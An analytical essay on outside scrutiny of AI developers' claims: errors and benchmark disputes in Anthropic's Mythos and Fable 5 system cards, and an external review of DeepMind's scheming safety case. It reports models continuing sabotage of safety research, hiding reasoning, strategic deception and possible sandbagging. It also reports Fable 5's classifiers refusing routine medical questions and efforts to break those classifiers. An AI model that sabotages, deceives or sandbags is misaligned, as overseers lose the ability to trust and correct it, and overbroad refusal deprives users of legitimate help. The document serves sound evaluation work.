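Wiblin restated Anthropic's security claims, but in the same episode he assessed its alignment claims much more carefully. Anthropic had called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin. He thought this was probably true but gave reasons not to rely on it. Anthropic's measurements of the model's internal activity suggested that it privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of tests. A training error had also let the scoring system read the model's private reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (training by trial and reward), which could have taught the model to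 keep incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. When testers led the model to believe that it had begun sabotaging safety research, it continued in 7% of cases, against 3% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic called this disappointing, and Wiblin thought the word too mild. He took all these facts from Anthropic and used them to argue for doubting its headline claim.

### Errors inside the card

A long card also gives readers more chances to catch plain mistakes. One reader questioned a chart of how models respond to questions with false premises, such as questions about theories that don't exist. Anthropic had captioned it "Dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview had the highest bar, at 80%, which would make it the least honest model tested. But the text beneath the chart described Mythos Preview as the most consistent model and the most likely to push back on false premises. The reader concluded that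 the caption was probably wrong and the bars showed honesty.

A chart two pages later had a similar problem. It was labelled as showing hallucination rates (how often a model makes things up) and appeared to put Mythos Preview well above the others, while the text said it had the lowest rate. When the reader gave the whole card to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked for any problems with the charts, it listed this one first. Anthropic could have run the same check before publishing. Its four corrections on 8 April did not cover either chart.

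These errors are small, and a reader can work out the likely meaning by comparing a chart with the paragraph below it. But that paragraph is lost when someone copies the chart into a slide. It is also hard to know what the mislabelled charts imply about the reliability of numbers that outsiders cannot check against a second statement.

In *How good is Mythos?*, the newsletter Point Estimate described further problems with the card's programming test scores. A table gives the model 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, but a chart implies 84.8%. A Reddit user had spotted the discrepancy.

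In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in the related benchmark SWE-bench Verified and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Many of these had automatic checks that rejected correct solutions, for instance because they required a function name the problem never mentioned. A model that solved only the sound problems would score at most about 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least fifty or so of the faulty ones.

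Point Estimate argued that this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that memorised solutions were not a primary explanation for the improvement. The arithmetic is not conclusive, because a stronger model might sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, and OpenAI described the faulty problems as extremely difficult *or* impossible. Still, Point Estimate raised a substantive challenge to a claim in the card by comparing one developer's published figures with another's.

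### Several sceptics, one experiment

The best-known challenge to the security claims came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported that AISLE's researchers isolated the relevant code for flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them freely downloadable. All eight models spotted the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens (chunks of text). On a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, one of the eight recovered the full explanation and another recovered part of it. Fort concluded that the advantage in this field lies in the system around a model, not in the model itself.

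Fort acknowledged most of the limits. He wrote that the experiment did not show that small models could find and exploit such flaws from start to finish, and he published the transcripts. But the experiment skipped arguably most of the work, which is finding the flawed function in an operating system's vast amount of code. AISLE gave the models that function, and for OpenBSD the prompt even suggested what kind of arithmetic to think about.

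The small models also raised false alarms. After publication, a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of them the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort reran the experiment and added the results on 9 April. Six models each checked the faulty and repaired versions three times. They flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12 of 18.

The likelihood ratio used earlier to weigh a reviewer's verdict also applies to these models' flags. A flag is 18/18 ÷ 12/18 = 1.5 times as likely when the flaw is present as when it is absent. If one function in a hundred has a flaw, a flag raises a function's chance of having one from 1% to about 1.5%. That is close to useless for searching a large program, which the perfect detection score alone doesn't show. Only one model, GPT-OSS-120b, was right in all six of its runs, and it failed another of Fort's tests by flagging harmless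 code.

A commenter later complained that AISLE had given no false-positive rate, but Fort had given one for a single function, and it counted against the simple reading of his headline result. He took it as support for his view that the surrounding system matters most, since something has to filter out the false alarms. He may be right, but AISLE sells such a system. *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, a later post by Fort, advertised the company's product as a match for Mythos Preview at finding unknown flaws. That commercial interest is a reason to read AISLE's claims as closely as Anthropic's.

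Many people did not. Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that readers should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone has verified them independently, and listed four pieces of evidence against Anthropic. One was Groves's point about the Firefox test. Another, from a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus, was that the head of the AI company Hugging Face reported running the showcased flaws through small models. The other two were Fort's experiment and a remark by the security expert Bruce Schneier that finding these flaws did not require Mythos.

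The Hugging Face item and Fort's experiment are the same work. Newport quotes the head of Hugging Face as reporting that "those models recovered much of the same analysis", which appears word for word in Fort's post. A reader pointed out the duplication in the comments. Schneier's remark probably adds little independent evidence either. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a penetration tester (someone companies hire to attack their systems), reports that Schneier used AISLE's research as the main evidence for calling Mythos marketing hype, and that he appears to advise the company. So three of Newport's four findings come wholly or largely from one company's experiment, and by Newport's account Marcus relied on it too.

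The forum critic who had caught Wiblin's omission made the same mistake when citing AISLE. The critic described AISLE's work as an independent analysis that had found many of the same flaws with much smaller models, but left out AISLE's disclosure that its models had not searched for the flaws.

Two other companies tried to get closer to what Anthropic had done, and their results conflict.

- Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes giving whole files to five models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with a simple instruction to find the vulnerability. According to the penetration tester's review, none of them correctly identified the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw, and they mostly failed even when the researchers pointed to the right function.
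- Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw and one in a cryptography library, that only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw, and that both models got partway on two others.

AISLE and Vidoc tested some of the same models, so the difference probably lies in how the researchers divided up the code, what they asked for and how often they tried. This fits Fort's argument that the system around a model matters. It also means that neither result is much evidence of what the models could do in general. Both companies sell security products, although The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* presented their work as two independent replication efforts.

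Vidoc's result is the better evidence against Anthropic, because its models worked on whole files with an open coding tool. But Vidoc was looking for flaws already known to exist. Semgrep's *Mythos* compared such demonstrations to vendors rushing to show that their tools could detect Heartbleed, a notorious 2014 flaw, after someone else had announced it.

### Results from people who tested the model

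The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to the model, so it could test it directly rather than rely on the card. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

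AISI also disclosed that its simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once given access to the network, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model did not finish a harder simulation, of an industrial site. Anthropic had described very similar external results in the card, with the same kind of caveats, but did not name the testers or give the number of attempts, so readers learned that the model had "solved" a network simulation but not that it had failed seven times out of ten.

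Point Estimate used AISI's figures to argue that the jump was small. Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt, so Mythos Preview's being the first to finish was a smaller advance than it sounded. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, then finished in 2 of 10 attempts, too few runs to distinguish its result from Mythos Preview's 3. *How good is Mythos?* fitted trend lines to earlier models' scores on several security tests, pooled the results, and estimated that Mythos Preview was less than a month ahead of the trend.

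Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a very different figure a month or so later. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single index.

| | *How good is Mythos?* (May 2026) | Epoch AI (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, months ahead of trend | 0.75 (2.6 at the 90th percentile) | 7 (90% interval 3–13) |
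| GPT-5.5, months ahead of trend | 1.4 (4.8 at the 90th percentile) | 3 (90% interval 1–5) |
| Version of Mythos Preview | Largely an early one | The one Anthropic's partners received |

Much of the gap exists because there were two versions of the model, and some testers had worked with an early one whose security skills were close to GPT-5.5's. AISI later tested the version that Anthropic had given its partners in April, which finished the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. The first round of outside tests had therefore understated the abilities of the model that companies were using, and anyone who relied on those tests underestimated it too.

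The choice of benchmarks explains some of the remaining disagreement. Point Estimate's strongest evidence against a leap was CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, on the trend line, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Newport had read the gain over Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark as solid, incremental progress. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, partly because about 5% of its descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. Models of quite different ability get similar scores on a saturated benchmark.

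Newer tests that are harder to max out show a wider gap. ExploitBench, for example, asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The penetration tester reports that Mythos Preview reached the top level on 16 to 18 of them and GPT-5.5 on one or two. ExploitBench partly answers the objection to the Firefox test because it leaves standard protections on, but it does not require the model to escape the browser's sandbox.

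Anthropic also influenced Epoch AI's estimate. It created one of the four benchmarks that account for much of the jump, and Epoch AI took the model's perfect score on that benchmark from a remark that the model had exploited every flaw tested. The interval of 3 to 13 months is also wide. But even its lower end is above Point Estimate's optimistic case, and the results from AISI and ExploitBench are consistent with this. On exploits, Newport's suggestion that Mythos Preview might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks looks wrong.

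The evidence on finding flaws is weaker, because most of the reports come from organisations that Anthropic had chosen and supplied with credits. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April, and the penetration tester's review attributes 271 of them to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update reports that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May.

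The results were more modest for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, where Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. These figures are among the few public counts of the kind Schneier had asked for. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier AI tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and other tools had already found the easier flaws, so the results show little about how the model does on ordinary software.

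Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, but that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It expected the same to hold for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released that week. Epoch AI thought the new model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws were serious. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and Epoch AI could not say how much of the spring surge came from the model and how much from the money. A fair comparison would give an older model the same code and budget.

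## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: outside testing of a model behind safeguards

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale but tried a compromise with its successor, which it released on 9 June 2026 under two names, Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners (at first those in Project Glasswing) and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Both have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable 5 adds classifiers, separate programs that step in when they detect a dangerous subject.

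The card covering both models is 319 pages long, 75 more than the card for Mythos Preview. Outsiders could also buy and test a product this time, which they could not do in April. But most of the card's boldest claims are about Mythos 5, and people who tested Fable 5 could not always get an answer from it or be sure which model had answered.

### Why Anthropic put classifiers in front of the model

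The case for classifiers was strongest in biology. Anthropic uses the label CB-2 for a model that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of this, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 might already replace such specialists in a few areas. In computer security, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous public model, on skills such as developing exploits.

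Other classifiers look for distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers) and for work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competitors. Anthropic argued that classifiers would enforce the ban on the people most willing to break it, and that speeding up developers with weaker safeguards could be dangerous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended this argument in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* but acknowledged that it also suits Anthropic commercially.

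In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice. Developers using the API, the interface for other companies' software, get a refusal with a reason unless they have opted into the same fallback. Anthropic admitted that it had favoured coverage over precision to launch sooner.

The card originally said that Anthropic would make Fable 5 less useful for AI development without telling the user, for instance by altering the user's prompt or steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it switched to visible fallback within 48 hours and apologised. It explained that evaders can learn from a visible block which wording triggers it, so the classifier has to flag a broader range of requests.

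The hidden version would have been much worse for outside testers, because someone measuring Fable 5's skill at AI research could have recorded a low score with nothing in the logs to explain it. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the 0.03% figure, and many users didn't believe it. Still, they knew about the measure only because Anthropic had disclosed it, and their complaints changed the product in two days. Disclosure can therefore lead to changes even when nobody has verified the numbers.

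Outsiders tested the security classifiers. Anthropic concluded that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". By Mowshowitz's account of the card, the UK's AI Security Institute needed a few hours to get a single harmful answer and two days to get the model working through longer attacks. Two other outside firms failed entirely, and about 2,000 private submissions from contestants produced no universal method. Anthropic's description is fair for most attackers but overstates the difficulty for a skilled team with a week to spare.

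### An audit of the card, without the model

The Norwegian research institute Simula instead examined only the system card. For *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, its Centre for AI Security and Safety, led by Michael Riegler, compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how much an outsider could verify.

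It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal test frameworks or proprietary methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that the public API does not offer. Differences in method can change a score a lot, as on RE-Bench, and outsiders often can't find out what method produced these results.

On 25 June Anthropic corrected the card's description of its in-house version of BenchCAD, a benchmark listed among the image and design tests. The original description included a grading change that was not yet in place when Anthropic ran the tests behind the published scores, and readers had no way to notice. Anthropic wrote that it had run the majority of the card's evaluations in-house, so readers can compare many of the results on the added pages with one another but not with outside results. The same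 day, Anthropic also changed the alignment risk in the executive summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card, an inconsistency that a patient reader could have caught.

Simula was harshest about safety regressions, which it said Anthropic had reported quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Its main example, from the UK institute's testing, was that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The rates were 14% for Mythos 5 and 2% for Mythos Preview, on a test of whether the model *continues* sabotage already under way, so they don't show how often it would start any. Simula left out that condition when it said the model "actively works against" attempts to evaluate it. In April, Anthropic had also reported a higher rate for Mythos Preview, 7%, on what looks like the same kind of test, and against that figure the rate has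 only doubled.

The charge of burying bad news fits this result. Anthropic said in the executive summary that the model was "slightly behind Mythos Preview" on alignment but gave no figure for sabotage, and it compared the model only with Opus 4.8 in the alignment passage of its launch post. The charge fits Simula's self-harm example less well, because Anthropic admitted in the executive summary that the model had got worse there. Anthropic added that new standing instructions in its own app had largely fixed the problem, but those instructions don't help people who use the model through other companies' software.

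Simula reported a decline in resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic pointed to the best result yet on one outside benchmark, and Mowshowitz found a decline mainly in web browsing. All three can be true because the card covers several settings.

Simula found regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 comparable to those in Anthropic's. It judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about comparisons with other models and about contamination, meaning test questions that had leaked into the training data and might inflate scores. But Anthropic left out some details about contamination that its earlier cards had included. Simula also criticised the hidden safeguard, without mentioning that Anthropic had already replaced it.

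Simula published while nobody could use either model. A US export control order had barred foreign nationals from using either one, and to comply, Anthropic shut both down for all users. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### Scoring a model that passes questions to another

Benchmark companies had tested Fable 5 before the shutdown, and had to decide how to handle the questions it would not answer. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter collected their choices in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis (2026), which had tested the model before release at Anthropic's invitation, let Opus 4.8 answer flagged questions and published one blended score. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also used this fallback, and the company published a second set of scores that counted refusals as failures. The team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, separated the tasks Fable 5 finished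 alone from the rest. ARC Prize, which runs puzzle tests with secret questions, requires model providers to keep no data, but Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to accept 30 days' storage.

| Tester | How often the safeguards stepped in | What the tester did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, overall index | About 8% of tasks | Counted Opus 4.8's answers | 64.9, first place |
| Artificial Analysis, Humanity's Last Exam | 9% | Counted Opus 4.8's answers | 53%, first place |
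| Artificial Analysis, office work (GDPval-AA) | 2% | Counted Opus 4.8's answers | First place |
| Vals AI, science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Nearly always on biology | Published both versions | 93% with fallback, 56% without |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks | Separated the tasks | 22.8% alone, 22.0% combined |
| ARC Prize | Not tested at launch | Declined to send its secret questions | None |

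Anthropic estimated that fallback occurs in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is consistent with the table, because benchmarks contain far more hard science than ordinary use does.

The effect of the blending varies widely between benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI's two scores for Fable 5 differ by 37.6 points, all from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right. About two-fifths of the correct answers credited to Fable 5 therefore came from the older model, and without them Fable 5 drops from second place to 94th. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, Opus 4.8 scored a little under 46% by itself. If it did about as well on the 9% of questions it took over, it supplied roughly 4 of Fable 5's 53 points, and Fable 5 would still have come first without them.

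The Agents' Last Exam team compared all the models on the tasks Fable 5 had finished alone, where it passed 22.8%, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. This is a sound measurement of performance on those tasks, so *Claude's Benchmark Problems* went too far in concluding that Anthropic's measures had made direct measurement of the model's capabilities impossible. The results can't be extended to the remaining tasks, though, and those include the subjects in which Anthropic's claims are most alarming.

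In July, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) published a more detailed study, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, which tested Fable 5, two older Claude models and GPT-5 on eight sets of medical questions. Fable 5 refused 17% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 20% about research abstracts and 99.4% on RareBench, which asks for likely diagnoses from the symptoms of a rare disease. The other models refused almost no text questions. The abstract gives Fable 5's refusal rates as 8.0% to 99.4%, but that range covers only six of the eight sets. Those six account for all 1,945 refusals in the study, so there were none on the other two, both of radiology images.

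Okonkwo and colleagues concluded that Fable 5 matched or beat every rival wherever it answered. Their main table doesn't establish this, because it compares Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on all questions. On the licensing questions, Fable 5 got 96.6% of the 1,051 it answered right, and GPT-5 got 96.0% of all 1,273 right. The study's other counts imply that GPT-5 correctly answered between 179 and 222 of the questions Fable 5 refused. GPT-5's accuracy on the other 1,051 was therefore between 95.1% and 99.2%, so Fable 5 could be slightly ahead or clearly behind.

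Okonkwo and colleagues mislabelled the RareBench refusal rates by disease group. They wrote that under their original prompt the rate ranged from 99.7% in a group dominated by inherited metabolic disorders in children to 48.8% in a group where the answered cases were mostly adult autoimmune disease. But the model failed to refuse only seven questions in the whole test under that prompt, so no group of 82 cases could have had a rate near 49%. The group figures add up to 1,011 refusals out of 1,115, which exactly matches the result of a second run with plainer wording. The type of disease may well affect refusals, but the evidence for this comes from the second run. Either way, a filter meant to stop weapons work was blocking questions about phenylketonuria, a metabolic disorder.

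The study also found no fallback to Opus 4.8. This confirmed Anthropic's statement in the card that API requests do not fall back by default, but the study treated it as a departure from Anthropic's documentation.

Any of these scores could also go out of date without a new model release. When Fable 5 returned in July, Mercor reran its software engineering benchmark. Success at connecting systems hardly changed (61.3% to 59.3%), but success at diagnosing faults from monitoring data fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. Scores on its benchmark of general office work were flat. Users had been complaining that the model had become less capable. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside tester showed within a day that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had not disclosed.

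In September, Anthropic was more open about how much the safeguards lower performance. It released version 5.1 of both models and put them in one table for the first time, and paddo noted a gap of 5.1 points between them on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Vals AI's outside test, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), found that counting tasks that needed fallback as failures lowers the score from 85.0% to 79.0%. The methods differ, but the two gaps are within a point of each other. ARC Prize's objection also seems to have been temporary, since AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI-1 Verified* listed a score of 98.5% for Fable 5 by October.

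### Reading the card for everyone else

Few people will read all 319 pages of the card, and many who want to know what is in it rely on someone like Mowshowitz. His reviews go through a card in order, with long quotations and commentary that is sometimes approving, sometimes worried and sometimes sarcastic. He skips what he thinks has not changed. Fable 5 would not discuss its card with him, so he used Opus 4.8 instead.

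Reviews like this vary in how much they test. In April, Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that he was taking Anthropic's word for its security claims about Mythos Preview, and explained why. In June he argued that Anthropic should have tested resistance to malicious attacks using Fable 5 with its safeguards on, since that is what customers get. He also examined how much outside agreement was worth. Anthropic had called METR's testing consistent with its view that Mythos 5 could not yet replace its researchers. METR's finding, as he quotes it, was that the model probably could not *fully and reliably* automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Mowshowitz believed this and called it "a hell of a threshold", which a much stronger model could also fail to meet.

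His short passage on biology is about an exercise in which six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop fungus. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists.

| Mowshowitz's statement | Where it comes from | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams | Quoted | The same |
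| The work took 16 hours instead of 580 | Inferred | Graders estimated 72.5 working days without AI |
| Access to Mythos was worth more than specialist knowledge | Inferred | The model appeared to cancel out the specialists' advantage |
| The "real" CB-2 threshold has probably been crossed | His own view, against Anthropic's | The model does not cross CB-2 |
| An attacker could get round the classifiers with a lot of effort | Paraphrased, inaccurately | A determined state might gain access, for example by stealing the weights |

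The 580 hours convert correctly to 72.5 eight-hour days, but they are an estimate, and no team worked without AI. Each team also had two people, so if the graders were estimating the time for one person, the saving is about 18-fold, not 36-fold. The exercise can't support the claim about access because all six teams had the model. It only compared generalists with specialists. The sample was also very small. If background made no difference, the top two of the six teams would both be generalists one time in five.

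The independent judgement in Mowshowitz's review is his view of the CB-2 threshold. He distinguished the threshold's wording from the danger it is meant to catch, and argued that the danger had arrived. Much of the support for this came from Anthropic, which had written that the model could probably speed up expert teams and materially raise their chances of success. But Anthropic concluded otherwise because the model is weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors. Mowshowitz left this reason out, so someone who read only his review would think Anthropic had no answer to a frightening result.

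The last row matters in practice because the two risks have different remedies. Someone worried about jailbreaks would ask for better classifiers, but stolen weights come without any classifiers, so the remedy for theft is better security at Anthropic.

Mowshowitz and his readers could not settle the disagreement by repeating the exercise, because the biology classifiers that Anthropic added in response to results like this one stop outside biologists from trying it on Fable 5. Only users Anthropic vets can get the same abilities from Mythos 5.

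## The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming

Mowshowitz could dispute Anthropic's conclusion about biology, but he had only the conclusion and some of the reasons for it. Google DeepMind had given its critics more to examine in May 2025, when Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The paper included a diagram of a safety case for the claim that DeepMind's models were not capable of doing severe harm by scheming. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned objectives, meaning goals the developers did not intend.

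### The argument from inability

DeepMind argued that its models lacked two abilities a schemer would need, not that they had good intentions. The first, situational awareness, is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running. The second, stealth, is the ability to get around basic oversight, and DeepMind set the bar for it at the level of the most skilled humans. It reasoned that ordinary supervision has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar supervision would need the same level of skill to do so.

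| Step in the argument | Support DeepMind offered |
|---|---|
| A misaligned model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm | "Expert consensus", with two works cited |
| People under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm | "Threat modelling and examples" |
| Oversight of AI will be at least as strong as oversight of people | An assumption, with doubts that DeepMind listed itself |
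| The model is less stealthy than the most skilled people | Five tests, with a few human scores for comparison |
| The model lacks basic situational awareness | Eleven tests, most of which it failed |

If severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, a model that lacks either ability can't cause it. So if one set of tests wrongly finds an ability missing, the conclusion still holds as long as the other set is right. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is 80% sure the model lacks stealth and 80% sure it lacks awareness, and that the two judgments are independent. The chance that it lacks at least one is then 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%.

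### Six reviewers and a list of doubts

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) appeared eleven months later, on 23 April 2026. The six reviewers worked with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case before. They used DeepMind's case to experiment with how to review one, and spent four person-months on it.

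The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method from the engineering of safety-critical systems. A developer splits the main claim of a safety case into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. The developer must state why the smaller claims add up to the larger one at each split, and why each piece of evidence supports its claim. Reviewers attach each doubt, called a defeater, to the exact step it challenges. The developer must then answer the doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

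All six reviewers read the safety case alone before discussing it, to avoid groupthink. Two of them then took separate branches of the diagram and criticised each other's work. The team also read the works DeepMind had cited, drew up its own list of ways a deployed model could cause harm, and wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters and mark ten as doubts that DeepMind had already raised. An eleventh, that a pass mark was arbitrary, is close to DeepMind's own admission that its thresholds were "somewhat arbitrary". Seven of the other nine concern the wording of the claim or the theory of what harm requires, which outsiders can examine about as well as insiders. The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had called the ten doubts it had raised important but said the case would hold for the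 near future anyway, without explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Asking DeepMind what the claim meant

The reviewers had to work out what DeepMind was claiming before they could judge whether it was true. In the safety case's diagram, the top-level claim is that a given model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which, read literally, includes harm from accidents. But the text is mostly about severe harm *via scheming*, and the abstract uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable".

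Before the project started, Phuong clarified the intended claim at the reviewers' request. The reviewers thank Phuong but don't reproduce the answer. They understood, presumably from that exchange, that DeepMind had meant the broad version because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. They still recommended narrowing the claim or adding arguments to cover the rest of it.

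The strength of their best counterexample depends on which version is right. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses. The incident seems to refute the claim that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. But nobody at CrowdStrike was scheming, so it is very weak evidence against the narrow version.

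It also depends on what counts as severe. DeepMind's safety case doesn't define the term. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a separate 2025 paper from the company (Shah et al.), describes severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers set the threshold at more than $1 billion of economic damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike's update meets that threshold but might well not count as severe under DeepMind's description.

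The published reasoning let outsiders challenge a particular step without access to the model, but they needed someone at DeepMind to tell them whether their objection applied to the company's actual argument. A reader who can't write to Phuong has only the reviewers' one-sentence account of what DeepMind meant.

The reviewers could not work out what the safety case was for. They listed 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation, and held the case to the standard for a deployment decision. That choice explains many of the gaps they found, such as the lack of a hazard log, a numerical risk target or a definition of the system under discussion. A research paper would not normally contain any of these, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that the gaps reflect the state of the field.

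DeepMind's later conduct suggests that the stricter standard was fair. In the September 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company called its misalignment thresholds illustrative and gave no risk acceptance criteria for them. Two months later, outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind responded that severe harm was still very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. The company was now using its argument from May, whatever its original purpose, to discount an unwelcome result.

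### Where the links were weak

The step about human oversight had the least support. DeepMind had labelled that support "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. As counterexamples, they cited failures at CrowdStrike, the trading firm Knight Capital and the bank Société Générale. They also cited one of DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

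DeepMind's evidence for an "expert consensus" on situational awareness was also weak. It cited two works. Cotra's 2022 essay supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some awareness, but doesn't establish how much. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, makes a similar case, but it also discusses alignment failures that need no situational awareness, and DeepMind left those out.

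The reviewers used likelihood ratios to weigh the test results but declined to give numbers, because the estimates would have been subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on these tests, and only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests carried much weight.

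The review has inconsistencies of its own. In one appendix the reviewers treat two of the other stealth tests as nearly uninformative, and in another they call the same two tests weak evidence against DeepMind. They also write that DeepMind tested only the language model at the core of a larger system, although they describe the awareness tests as involving an agent working on a Linux computer. Elsewhere they write that DeepMind "mainly" tested the language model, which is easier to defend.

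Some of their standards are impossible for any developer to meet. They say that safety-critical industries typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate this by testing a system from the outside. The arithmetic supports this. If a model fails a task in all of *n* independent attempts, its true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at each test, so failing all 50 would show only that its success rate was below about 6%. Showing that the rate was below one in a billion would take about three billion failed attempts. The reviewers conclude that developers also need other kinds of evidence, such as operating records and checks on the organisation.

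They also disputed the argument that the two sets of tests back each other up. In their view, a model with only one of the abilities might still do harm, since its surroundings could supply some of what it lacked, so DeepMind should show that both are absent. With the same invented figures as before, the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, compared with 96% under DeepMind's structure. Even 96% was too high, because the two doubts are related. A model that deliberately underperformed in testing (known as sandbagging) could spoil both sets of results at once. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but didn't argue that it could be ruled out.

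Showing that a model lacks both abilities would not be enough to establish the broad claim, because the reviewers describe accidents that require neither, such as an employee giving a model far too much access. DeepMind would have to narrow the claim or argue separately about accidents.

### Advice to developers and reviewers

Barrett and colleagues want developers to state which decision a safety case supports, which system and setting it covers, which steps are weakest and what evidence would overturn it. If some evidence has to stay private, they want the developer to disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. They also want the company to sign the case instead of named employees, partly because people find giving and receiving criticism uncomfortable.

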